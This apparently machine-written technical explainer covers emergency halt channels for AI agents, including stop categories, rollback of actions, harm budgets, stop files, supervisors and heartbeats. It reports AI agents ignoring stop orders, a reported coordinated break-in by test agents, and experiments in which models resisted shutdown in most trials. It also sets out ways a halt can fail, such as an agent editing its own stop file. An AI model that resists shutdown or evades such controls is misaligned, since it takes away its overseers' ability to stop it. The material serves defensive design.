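# Emergency halt channels for AI agents: stopping them when infrastructure fails or people panic, and deciding when they may resume

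## What an emergency halt channel is and how one fails

An emergency halt channel is a means of stopping an AI agent without the agent's cooperation and, ideally, without relying on the systems the agent runs on. An agent here means an AI model together with the program that runs it and lets it act through tools, accounts and machines. It can sort mail, edit files, place orders or operate equipment with little supervision. The channel is the whole path from the decision to stop, through a signal and the device or service that acts on it, to confirmation that the agent has stopped. Escalators, trains and chemical plants have had such paths for decades. Agents are harder to stop, partly because their parts run on machines with different owners, and partly because people usually reach an agent by typing it a message, which does not in itself stop it.

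### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, set an open-source agent called OpenClaw to work on her email. It ran on a Mac mini at her home, and she gave it orders by chat from her phone. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced with a description of her screenshot, she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when the mail reached that limit, the program compressed the earlier part of the conversation, a step known as compaction, and lost her instruction to wait.

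At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini. In a later message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she said she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host", meaning she had the operating system end the programs running there. Accounts of the damage differ, though they all rely on her posts. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

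OpenClaw already had a stop command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" is hard-coded into the program. But the program compares whole messages with a fixed list of phrases, and her wording apparently matched none of them at the time. The developers extended the list within days. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) mention "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and tolerance for trailing exclamation marks, and the list in OpenClaw's *FAQ* now contains all three of the orders she typed. Under the current default settings, a message that is not on the list is added to the conversation, and the model reads it at the next break between steps. If the February version worked the same way, the model received her orders as a few more lines of text in an already long conversation.

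Yue's messages were requests, whereas her action at the Mac mini was a halt. A request is text that the model weighs along with the rest of its input. A halt acts on the program, the machine, the accounts or the connections, and takes effect whatever the model produces next. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) places the boundary in the agent program. A model asked to send an email only outputs a request to send it, and the program that holds the account does the sending. Because that program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it. The same chat window can carry both kinds of message. A bare "stop" that the program recognises is a halt, whereas "STOP OPENCLAW" in February was a request, and users can't tell from a phone screen which kind they have sent. Experiments in which models interfered with their own shutdown give a further reason not to rely on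 requests, but in Yue's case a lost instruction was enough to make them fail, without any such interference.

### The parts of an agent, and six places to halt it

A running agent works in a loop. The agent program sends the model the task and the conversation so far. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as searching an inbox. The program carries out the request with its own credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service), adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. It may also start background processes or schedule later jobs, which can continue without further calls to the model.

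An agent's program and its model usually run on servers belonging to different firms. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that almost all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which the model developers run themselves. A company that deploys an agent therefore often controls only part of it.

Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt such a system. In the table below, the deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent into use.

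| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | New output | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's use of a given tool | The program, which may retry, substitute another tool or take another route |
| The agent program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The program | The model, for everyone else who calls it; the program too, if it starts again elsewhere |
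| The model's servers | Model provider | Answers to the program's requests | The program, with tool calls already issued |
| The compute hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Access to the processors the model needs | Probably the same as for the model's servers |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Equipment on that supply | Anything on another supply |

The entry for compute hardware is partly an inference. Perez observes only that today's export controls govern who may acquire the processors, not how they operate. The inference is that the agent program should keep running after a halt at the processors, as it does after a halt at the model's servers, because it normally sits on other machines. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that investigators would need afterwards.

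None of the six halts undoes what an agent has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. Stopping Yue's agent did not restore any mail it had already removed. Perez also warns that the list is incomplete. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated through a shared software repository, and about 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The repository was a seventh site for a halt, because cutting it off would have interrupted the agents' coordination.

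A halt at any of these places can be narrow or broad. Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and can block one network address or many. A broad halt does more collateral damage, but it may still be the right choice when nobody knows exactly where the agent is running, because a narrow halt requires knowing that.

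Yue was comparatively well placed to stop the program, because she owned the machine it ran on and could have unplugged it or withdrawn the program's access to her mail account. In a business deployment, those controls may be split among an IT department, a cloud company and a software supplier. Perez's main complaint is that no single party can then stop the whole system.

### The four links of a halt channel

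Control of a site is useless unless a stop command can reach it. A halt channel has four links: a decision to stop, a signal that transmits the decision, an actuator that stops the agent, and confirmation that the agent has stopped. If any link breaks, the agent may keep running, or it may stop without anyone knowing for sure that it has.

People can fail to decide even when all the other links work. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did at 5:21. He died ten days later. People observing an agent may have even less to prompt a decision, because it can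 drift away from its task through steps that each look reasonable.

Yue's attempt failed at the signal link. She had decided to stop the agent, and her messages arrived, but the program did not treat them as a command. A signal link can also fail by accepting a stop from the wrong person. In March 2026 a security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), disclosed that unauthorised senders could trigger OpenClaw's stop phrases. Perez cites a worse case, in which a stranger changed his display name to match an owner's and persuaded an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over administrative privileges. Some products may offer no signal. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop, and four had none despite running autonomously.

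The actuator is whatever stops the agent, such as a relay, an operating system, or a login service that revokes a key. It can receive a valid signal and still fail to stop everything it should. OpenClaw's FAQ gives one procedure for aborting a run and another for stopping background processes that the agent has started, which suggests that the first does not stop them. The second procedure is to ask the agent to kill the process, so it depends on the agent complying when the user has most reason to doubt that it will. Other actuators stop too much. On some of the business platforms in the agent index, the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

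Confirmation is the easiest link to forget, because people tend not to check a stop that seems to have worked. When the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, but didn't know where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could check its own machines but could not confirm that the agents had halted. Ordinary deployments have a milder version of this problem, since 12 of the 30 indexed agents offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. An agent's assurance that it has stopped is weak evidence, because it comes from the model that someone is trying to stop.

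### Terms for judging a channel

An out-of-band path is one that the agent does not use and cannot change. A bank customer who distrusts an email and calls the number printed on their bank card is checking out-of-band, because someone who forged the email could not change that number. Yue's chat messages were in-band because they went through the same conversation the agent was working from. The Mac mini's keyboard was better, but the agent could run commands on that machine, so a more hostile agent might have interfered there. Unplugging the machine from the wall was an out-of-band option because the agent had no control over the plug.

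A shared dependency is anything that an agent and its halt channel, or two halt channels, both need in order to work. For example, a cordless phone that needs mains electricity stops working in the power cut its owner wants to report.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several protections at once. A traveller who plugs two alarm clocks into the same socket will oversleep if that socket loses power. The socket is the shared dependency, which may go unnoticed for years, and the loss of power is the common-cause failure.

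A fail-safe system is designed to stop when it loses power, signal or contact. On many lawnmowers, for example, the engine cuts out when the user lets go of the handle. Perez notes that chemical plants commonly use the same principle, so that losing power or signal moves the process towards a predetermined safe condition. OpenClaw's chat command had the opposite default, since the agent kept running if it received no message or one it didn't recognise. Fail-safe design also causes unnecessary stops, because an agent that halts whenever it loses contact will halt in every network outage, including harmless ones.

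A few more terms recur in the design of halt channels.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | The condition in which a stopped agent and the systems it was acting on do the least harm | A lift standing at a floor with its doors open |
| Heartbeat | A regular signal whose absence is a reason to stop | A night guard's hourly call to the office |
| Lease | Permission to act that expires unless someone renews it | A parking ticket |
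| Trip | An automatic stop when a measured condition crosses a limit | A household circuit breaker |
| Time to halt | The time from the first harmful action to the last, including detection, decision, transmission and the finishing of actions under way | A car's stopping distance, which includes the driver's reaction |
| Reset | Releasing the stop control | Twisting a pressed emergency button back out |
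| Restart | Setting the agent working again, which is a separate decision | Pressing the machine's start button afterwards |

### Two demands on every channel

A halt channel has to work when infrastructure is down. Yue's phone route depended on the phone, a network connection, the chat service and the agent program. An outage at the chat service alone would have blocked that route while the deletions continued, because the agent reached her mailbox by another path. Extra protections help little if they share the same weak points. Some readers suggested that Yue use a second OpenClaw to watch the first, but it would have run the same program and might well have called the same model. Staufer and colleagues note the same weakness across the industry, where reliance on a few models creates potential single points of failure, including service outages.

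A frightened or hesitant person must also be able to use the channel. Yue works on AI alignment, yet she sent four messages in three minutes without using the one word that would have worked. Her agent's developers then made it accept "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and stop words in many languages, which fits the control to what people type under pressure. The riders at Davis station instead needed a push to act at all. After McCluskey's death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, the stop came within about two minutes. One rescue isn't proof that the campaign worked, but it is evidence of how much the time to a stop can depend on the decision link.

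Both demands favour a simple control with few steps and no login, but such a control is also open to misuse. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

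## Choosing the state in which the agent stops

Riders can fall when an escalator stops suddenly, and the problem is worse in chemical plants. Perez notes that an abrupt shutdown can release the very chemicals operators wanted to contain, so they shut the process down in a set order. Software agents need similar care. If an agent moves a customer's hotel booking by cancelling the old room and then reserving a new one, a halt between the two steps leaves the customer without a room.

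The builder of a halt channel has to decide what state the agent should stop in before deciding how to stop it. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez observes that the Act does not specify what counts as one.

### Three categories of stop

Machine builders already have terms for this choice. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for the company's robot arms. The standard covers machinery, so the agent column below adapts the categories to AI agents. A transaction in that column is a group of steps that makes sense only as a whole, such as cancelling one room and booking another.

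| Category | On a machine | On an agent | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power immediately | Kill the agent program at once | The program is dead, but it may leave half-written records and unlogged actions |
| 1 | Make a controlled stop, then remove power | Finish or undo the current transaction, then end the program | Records are consistent, but the agent has run a little longer |
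| 2 | Make a controlled stop and keep the power on | Freeze the program with its memory and conversation intact | Investigators can inspect the agent, and someone could also set it going again |

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* bases the choice of stop category on a risk assessment of the particular machine. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to the path and loses power once it stands still. The arm makes a category 0 stop when it exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of its controller develops a fault.

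The same rule suits agents. A controlled stop usually relies on the agent program, so if that program might be faulty or under an intruder's control, the operator should kill it and clean up afterwards. Even a trusted program should get a fixed time to stop and then be killed, whether or not it has finished cleaning up. wenglor's *Stop Category* similarly describes category 1 as a time-delayed disconnection of power.

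According to wenglor, a category 2 stop is unsuitable for emergencies and should be used only for changing operating modes. It leaves the machine's power on, so the machine can move again. Similarly, a frozen agent still holds its credentials and open connections. But freezing preserves evidence that killing the program would destroy. An operator can get most of the benefits of both by freezing the program and having outside services reject its credentials.

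### When stopping is the hazard

Cutting power makes most bolted-down robot arms safe, but a robot that balances on legs needs power to stay upright. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, warns in a report on humanoid robots that such a machine is "not necessarily in a safe state" even with the power off and every joint braked, because it can still topple.

Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* states that abruptly turning off motor power makes the company's robot drop. The company's *E-Stop Service* therefore offers two kinds of stop, one that cuts the power at once and one in which the robot tries to halt and sit down first. These correspond to categories 0 and 1.

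Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a harder case, in which stopping on lost contact, the usual fail-safe response, created a new danger. The safety controller for the company's humanoid, Digit, was outside the robot, and Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could halt under control when it lost contact. The company still keeps its deployed robots behind barriers. ISO, the international standards body, has a committee draft of a standard for industrial robots that could become unstable without power.

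IEEE's report outlines five levels of response to an emergency stop, a fault or a power failure. At the lowest level, the robot loses power. At the middle levels, it brakes, curls up, or surveys its surroundings and moves to a safe position. At the highest level, it always moves so that a collapse would not endanger anyone nearby. An AI agent's designer can aim for the equivalent of the highest level by having the agent work in small steps that each leave the records in order. This also protects against crashes and power cuts, which leave no time to run a shutdown routine.

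Robotaxis can stop without falling over, but they may stop in a bad place. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2026) adds that confirmation requests surged at about 5 p.m., replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

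Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and that some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it is probably counting stops rather than cars. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which roughly matches the remaining 4% of stops.

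A few of those stops did serious harm. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one emergency crew waited on hold for 53 minutes. The blackout had overloaded both the people who could release the cars and the phone line for reporting them.

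Waiting for confirmation is a sensible safe state for one car at a quiet junction, but it was a poor one for many cars at once on streets that fire engines needed. Waymo eventually ordered the cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves. In the standard's terms, the waiting cars resembled a category 2 stop and the parking order a category 1 stop.

Agents that pause for human approval can fail in the same way. If a shared service goes down and every agent in a company asks for guidance, the queue of requests grows. Meanwhile, the paused agents may be holding locks that prevent other programs from changing the same records. A pause should therefore have a time limit, after which the agent moves to a second state, for example by releasing its locks and abandoning the task.

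Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars send fewer requests. Both fixes address power cuts, but other disruptions have caused similar trouble. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) covers gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes traffic jams in November when cars could not get through flooded streets.

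### What a software agent leaves behind

An agent's unfinished work can be hard to find because it may be spread across several systems that keep running when the agent program stops. Jobs in a queue or a scheduler will still run, because another program starts them. A supplier that has received an order will still ship it. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to share its work, may run on other machines with their own credentials and continue after the first agent has stopped.

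Whether a halt leaves records half-written depends on where in the task the agent stops. A single database normally discards an unfinished transaction when the connection drops, but that doesn't protect a task that changes one company's database and then another's, as in the hotel example.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, notes that an agent often cannot literally undo payments, messages and deletions, because it does not own the systems involved. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers offer any mechanism for rolling back changes.

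Actions with unknown outcomes are especially hard to handle after a halt. If an agent sends a payment request and stops before the reply arrives, repeating the request may pay the bill twice, and dropping it may leave the bill unpaid. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an existing remedy, in which every request has a permanent identifier and the system keeps a lasting record of completed requests. Someone can then look up the payment after a halt, and repeating the request will not run it twice. Unknown outcomes also matter when someone clears leftover work before a restart.

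Different people may be responsible for stopping the agent and repairing its effects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the repair to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. A deployer should settle in advance who will make repairs, since a supplier may allow only an hour or two to cancel an order.

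### Sorting actions into abandon, complete and reverse

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by whether and how they can be undone. Actions in the first class change nothing in the outside world. A reversible action *a* has an inverse *a*⁻¹, and doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ has the same result as doing nothing. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a later action can make the result acceptable. For an irreversible action, no remedy exists or any remedy would take too many resources. The scheme draws on the saga, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long transaction with a compensating step.

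*Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies clearing a draft as reversible, a mistaken notification as compensable by a cancellation message, and a completed financial settlement as irreversible.

These classes describe finished actions, but a halt can interrupt an action partway through. Before deployment, the builder should apply the following procedure, which covers both cases, to every action the agent can take.

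1. Does the action change anything outside the agent's own conversation? If not, abandon it.
2. If the halt catches it halfway, will the receiving system discard the partial work? If so, abandon it.
3. If not, can ordinary software finish the action before the deadline, with a harmless result? If so, complete it.
4. Otherwise, or if the action has already finished and done harm, look for an inverse or a compensating action. If one exists, reverse the action, and record in advance who may do so, what it costs and how long the option lasts.
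5. If none exists, treat the action as irreversible and put a safeguard in front of it, such as approval or a delay during which someone can cancel it.

| What the halt catches | Class | What the cleanup does |
|---|---|---|
| A mailbox search | Abandon | Nothing |
| A partial write to one database | Abandon | Nothing, because the database discards it |
| Old room cancelled, new room not yet booked | Complete | Books the new room |
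| A mistaken order that has not shipped | Reverse | Cancels the order and pays any fee |
| A mistaken payment that has settled | Irreversible | Lists it for a person to pursue |

Tools rarely come with the details needed for step 4. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these labels do not directly specify an operation that reverses the tool's action, the authority needed to restore the earlier state, the cost of compensation, or how long deleted data remains recoverable. The builder has to find these out from each service.

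An action's class can also depend on the reason for the halt. During a network outage, completing a half-finished payment may be the cleanest way to stop. But if the agent is sending money to a thief, completing the payment gives the thief the money. The builder should therefore record a second class for each action that applies when the agent itself is under suspicion, and that class should never be "complete".

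The model is a poor choice for working out how to reverse the agent's actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that some systems ask a model to find the compensating action and its inputs, and that mistakes become more likely as retries complicate the conversation. It proposes using a log of what the agent did instead. *POLAR* (2026) describes a related system, STRATUS, whose undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions. A stack makes it easy to undo the latest action first, which matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones.

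A reversal also needs its own permission, as *Agent libOS* specifies. If a halt revokes the agent's credentials, the agent can no longer cancel orders, so the cleanup software needs separate credentials.

Reversing a change is harder when several agents change the same data, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out. Suppose one agent wrongly raises a stock count from 10 to 12, and another then sells 5 items, leaving 7. Restoring the count to 10 would erase the sale. The correct reversal subtracts the mistaken 2, leaving 5.

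### The harm budget

Some harm will survive any cleanup, so the builder needs an estimate of how much an agent can do before it stops:

harm = action rate × time to halt × harm per action

Suppose an agent makes 30 wrongful payments a minute, each costing $200. Detection takes 2 minutes, the decision to stop the agent 3, transmission 0.5 and settling payments already under way another 0.5, for a total of 6 minutes. In that time the agent makes 180 payments and loses $36,000. If the decision takes 30 seconds instead, the total falls to 3.5 minutes, 105 payments and $21,000. A rate limit reduces the loss by lowering the number of payments per minute.

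| Arrangement | Payments a minute | Minutes to halt | Payments made | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 6 | 180 | $36,000 |
| Faster decision | 30 | 3.5 | 105 | $21,000 |
| Rate limit | 10 | 6 | 60 | $12,000 |
| Both | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | $7,000 |

The builder can also start from the largest acceptable loss and calculate how long the halt may take. At $6,000 a minute, losses reach $10,000 in 1 minute and 40 seconds. Detection alone takes longer than that, so a faster decision would not be enough. With the rate limit, losses take 5 minutes to reach $10,000, and the builder only has to cut the decision time from 3 minutes to 2.

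A rate limit slows legitimate payments too, and it can delay detection. If the alarm goes off only after 60 wrongful payments, detection takes 2 minutes at the original rate but 6 minutes at the limited rate. The time to halt then rises to 10 minutes and the loss to $20,000, compared with $12,000 in the table.

Slowing the agent only after an alarm sounds is one way to spare legitimate work. The Singapore Consensus recommends a graduated response that begins with throttling and pausing and ends in full termination. If the alarm in the original example automatically cut the rate to 3 payments a minute, the agent would make 60 payments before the alarm and 12 in the 4 minutes after it, for a loss of $14,400. A false alarm would only slow service for a few minutes.

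A cap on the total gives more protection, because it works even if the halt channel fails. If the bank refuses to pay out more than $10,000 an hour from the account, the agent reaches the limit after 50 payments, or 100 seconds, and can't make any more payments until the next hour. The cap has to apply to the whole account, because ten sub-agents with separate caps could spend $100,000 an hour.

The formula assumes that each action does about the same harm, which is often untrue. A single command from Summer Yue's agent could trash a batch of old emails. A limit on commands per minute would not have stopped that command, but a limit on emails per command might have.

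## Stop files, process signals and heartbeats on the agent's machine

The nearest place to stop an agent is the machine its program runs on, and the simplest way is a stop file, a small file whose presence means stop. A person at the keyboard or a script can create one in a second, without a network. Something has to check for the file and act on it. This can be the model, the agent program, or a supervisor, which is a separate program that watches the agent from an account the agent cannot use. Each option makes the channel more independent of the agent than the one before.

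### Trusting the model to obey the file

*KILLSWITCH.md*, a convention published in March 2026, puts a plain-text file in the agent's project folder. The agent reads the file on startup. It lists spending limits, forbidden actions and three levels of response: slow down, pause and shut down. Its publishers call it "a file convention, not a library", meaning it includes no software to enforce the limits.

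Such a file is a sensible place to record limits for engineers and auditors, but it is a weak halt channel. An agent that reads it only at startup will miss later additions. Compaction can also remove its contents from the conversation, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction. A model may also keep working even when it has just read a stop order.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents respond to a halt order. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received the order while checking a server's health, either in a command's output, which is also how a model usually sees a file's contents, or as a message in the conversation. They mentioned the order in all 20 trials that put it in a message and in none of the 20 that put it in command output, and they never stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the order in command output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials. In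 a further test of six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that places stop text in web pages. The paper finds that this text halts agents only some of the time, that its success rate varies greatly between models, and that it also stops harmless agents.

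### Checking the file in the agent program

The agent program can check for the stop file before each action and end the loop if it finds one, so the model doesn't decide whether to stop. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) gives a short example that checks a stop flag before every step and also ends the run after 50 steps, in case nobody sets the flag.

The example needs two changes before real use. It keeps the flag in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts and that other programs normally can't change during a run. The flag should be in a file or in a small database, which Hemingway suggests for production. The agent also keeps running if the flag is missing, although Hemingway recommends the fail-safe default elsewhere in the post.

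In Munirathinam's six-model test, a check in the agent program stopped the agent in all 120 trials, with no further actions. Without the check, the agents took 195 actions after the halt order. The perfect score is expected, because the program ends the loop as soon as it finds the halt marker in a tool's output. The test confirmed that the code worked with all six models, and there were no false stops in 60 trials without a halt order. But anyone who can put the marker into a tool's output can also stop the agent. Using a file at a fixed location that only operators can write to avoids this problem.

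The check fails if an action runs outside the loop or is already under way. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. In every one, a developer could cancel a run and see it reported as cancelled, yet a tool's action could still take effect afterwards. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool was running on a separate thread, a part of the program that runs in parallel with the rest. Cancelling the run did not interrupt the thread.

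Pauses also let actions through. Five of the frameworks can pause for human approval before an action, but the pause stopped only its own branch of the work. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in one of them, LangGraph, and all 577 actions scheduled alongside a pause ran while the decision was pending, so refusing approval could not have prevented them.

A builder should therefore run the check immediately before each outside action, rather than once at the start of a step that may launch several. Khan's remedy is to route every outside action through a separate gate program. The gate prevented all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each record change, but it cannot block an action that bypasses it.

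### Running a supervisor under a separate account

A hung or compromised agent program may never reach its own check. A supervisor can still stop it, because the operating system can end a program from outside. The supervisor needs its own account, with permission to end the agent's processes (running programs). The agent's account must not have permission to end the supervisor's processes.

On Linux and macOS, the supervisor can end a process with either of two signals. SIGTERM is the polite one, which a program can catch in order to clean up, or ignore. SIGKILL is the forced one, which a program can neither catch nor ignore. The supervisor's loop uses both:

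1. Look for the stop file once a second. If it exists, or if the check fails with an error, continue to step 2.
2. Turn off automatic restarts and suspend the agent's scheduled jobs.
3. Send SIGTERM to all the agent's processes, so that the program can finish or undo its current transaction.
4. Wait for a fixed time, such as 10 seconds.
5. Send SIGKILL to every process that remains.
6. List the agent's processes again. If any are left, repeat step 5, and raise an alarm if they survive several attempts.
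7. Record the result in a log that the agent cannot edit, and notify the operator.
8. Keep watching, and kill anything new that starts under the agent's account. When someone removes the stop file, do not restart the agent.

This is a category 1 stop. If the agent itself is under suspicion, the supervisor should skip steps 3 and 4, which makes it a category 0 stop.

Step 2 comes early because many agents run under a service manager, software that starts programs and restarts them when they crash. If the supervisor kills only the agent's process, the service manager may treat this as a crash and start the agent again within seconds. The supervisor should instead tell the service manager to stop the agent and keep it stopped. Systemd, the usual service manager on Linux, then sends both signals itself, but by default it waits 90 seconds between them. The payment agent in the earlier example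 would lose another $9,000 if it kept working through that wait, so the builder should set a shorter one.

Step 2 also covers scheduled jobs, which would otherwise keep running after the agent stops. Before suspending them, the supervisor should save a list of them for whoever later decides on a restart.

An agent starts child processes to run commands, and these often keep running after the agent's own process ends. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a supervisor for agents that run scientific simulations. At first, the supervisor's signals reached an agent but not its simulation, which ran in a separate session. The supervisor now signals the whole process tree. In a test with 16 agents, the supervisor killed one, and that agent's simulation had stopped 58 milliseconds later.

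Two agents in the same project kept running for about 16 and 24 minutes after their final reply because a command they had started was waiting for input that never came. An operator could not have relied on the reply as confirmation that they had stopped.

Following the process tree can still miss a process whose parent has already exited. Linux control groups are more reliable. A control group is a set of processes that the operating system tracks together. Child processes join their parent's group automatically, and the agent cannot move them out if permissions are set correctly. The supervisor can freeze the whole group before killing it, so that no process starts a new one in the meantime.

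Freezing an agent doesn't recall messages it has already sent. When the simulation project paused all its agents for about ten seconds, none sent a new request to its model, but one request from before the pause still completed. Even SIGKILL can take effect late, for example when a process is waiting for a failed disk. The supervisor should therefore report success only when the process list is empty.

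### Heartbeats and watchdogs

With a stop file, the agent keeps running if nobody creates the file or if the supervisor has crashed. With a heartbeat file, the supervisor stops the agent unless a program on the operator's side keeps updating the file every few seconds. A watchdog timer similarly counts down and starts the stop if no program resets it before it reaches zero.

The value of a heartbeat depends on who sends it. A heartbeat from the operator's side shows that the agent is still in contact. One from the supervisor lets the agent program stop itself if the supervisor dies. One from the agent program shows only that it is running. Hemingway retells an account of a four-agent research system that ran for eleven days while every health check came back normal. Two agents were messaging each other in a loop, and the operators found out from a $47,000 bill.

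A heartbeat can also carry the stop order back to the agent. Khan tested Temporal, a system for running long tasks reliably, in which a task receives a cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat. A task that sent no heartbeats completed its action after the cancellation, while an otherwise identical task that sent them stopped before doing anything.

Heartbeats stop an agent more slowly than a stop file does. If a heartbeat is due every 10 seconds, and the supervisor acts after three missed beats and then allows 10 seconds for cleanup, the agent can run for about 40 seconds after the last heartbeat. In that time, the payment agent could make 20 payments and lose $4,000. If the supervisor instead checks for a stop file every second and allows the same cleanup time, the agent stops within about 11 seconds of the file's creation.

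Stopping the agent after two missed heartbeats instead of three would save 10 seconds but cause more false stops. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random, two in a row go missing about once a day (0.01² × 8,640 beats a day), and three in a row about once every four months (0.01³ × 8,640 = 0.0086 times a day). Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the builder should measure them before choosing a limit.

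The table compares the two kinds of file, assuming that a supervisor checks both and that heartbeats arrive over the network.

| Condition | Stop file | Heartbeat file |
|---|---|---|
| Full disk | The operator may be unable to create the file, so the agent keeps running | Updates may fail, so the agent stops, perhaps needlessly |
| Frozen machine | The agent and supervisor both freeze, and the agent carries on when the machine recovers | Both freeze, but the heartbeat is usually out of date on recovery, so the supervisor stops the agent |
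| Lost network | Someone at the machine can stop the agent, but a remote operator cannot | The agent stops by itself, even if the outage is harmless |
| Agent can write to the file | The agent can delete the file and keep running | The agent can update the file and keep running |

A partial freeze is worse than a complete one because, on an overloaded machine, the agent may keep working while the supervisor gets no processor time. A software watchdog may stall in the same way, which is one reason to add a hardware watchdog.

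A builder can combine the advantages of both methods in a single "run file", which must exist and be less than 30 seconds old for the agent to continue. An operator can stop the agent quickly by deleting the file, which normally works even when the disk is full. If the operator loses contact, the file goes out of date and the agent stops anyway. The heartbeat program must only update an existing file and never create one, or it will undo the operator's deletion within seconds. The file should also have its own small disk partition, so that it is not affected if the agent fills the main disk.

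### Experiments on interference with shutdown

None of these arrangements works if the agent changes the file. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown, in an experiment described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

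OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that compliance mattered even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%, while giving the instruction priority over all others lowered it to 2%. Munirathinam reports that the study ran more than 100,000 trials and that resistance peaked at 97% among models told to allow shutdown. That peak is higher than any of Thorstad's figures, presumably because it comes from a different version of the instructions.

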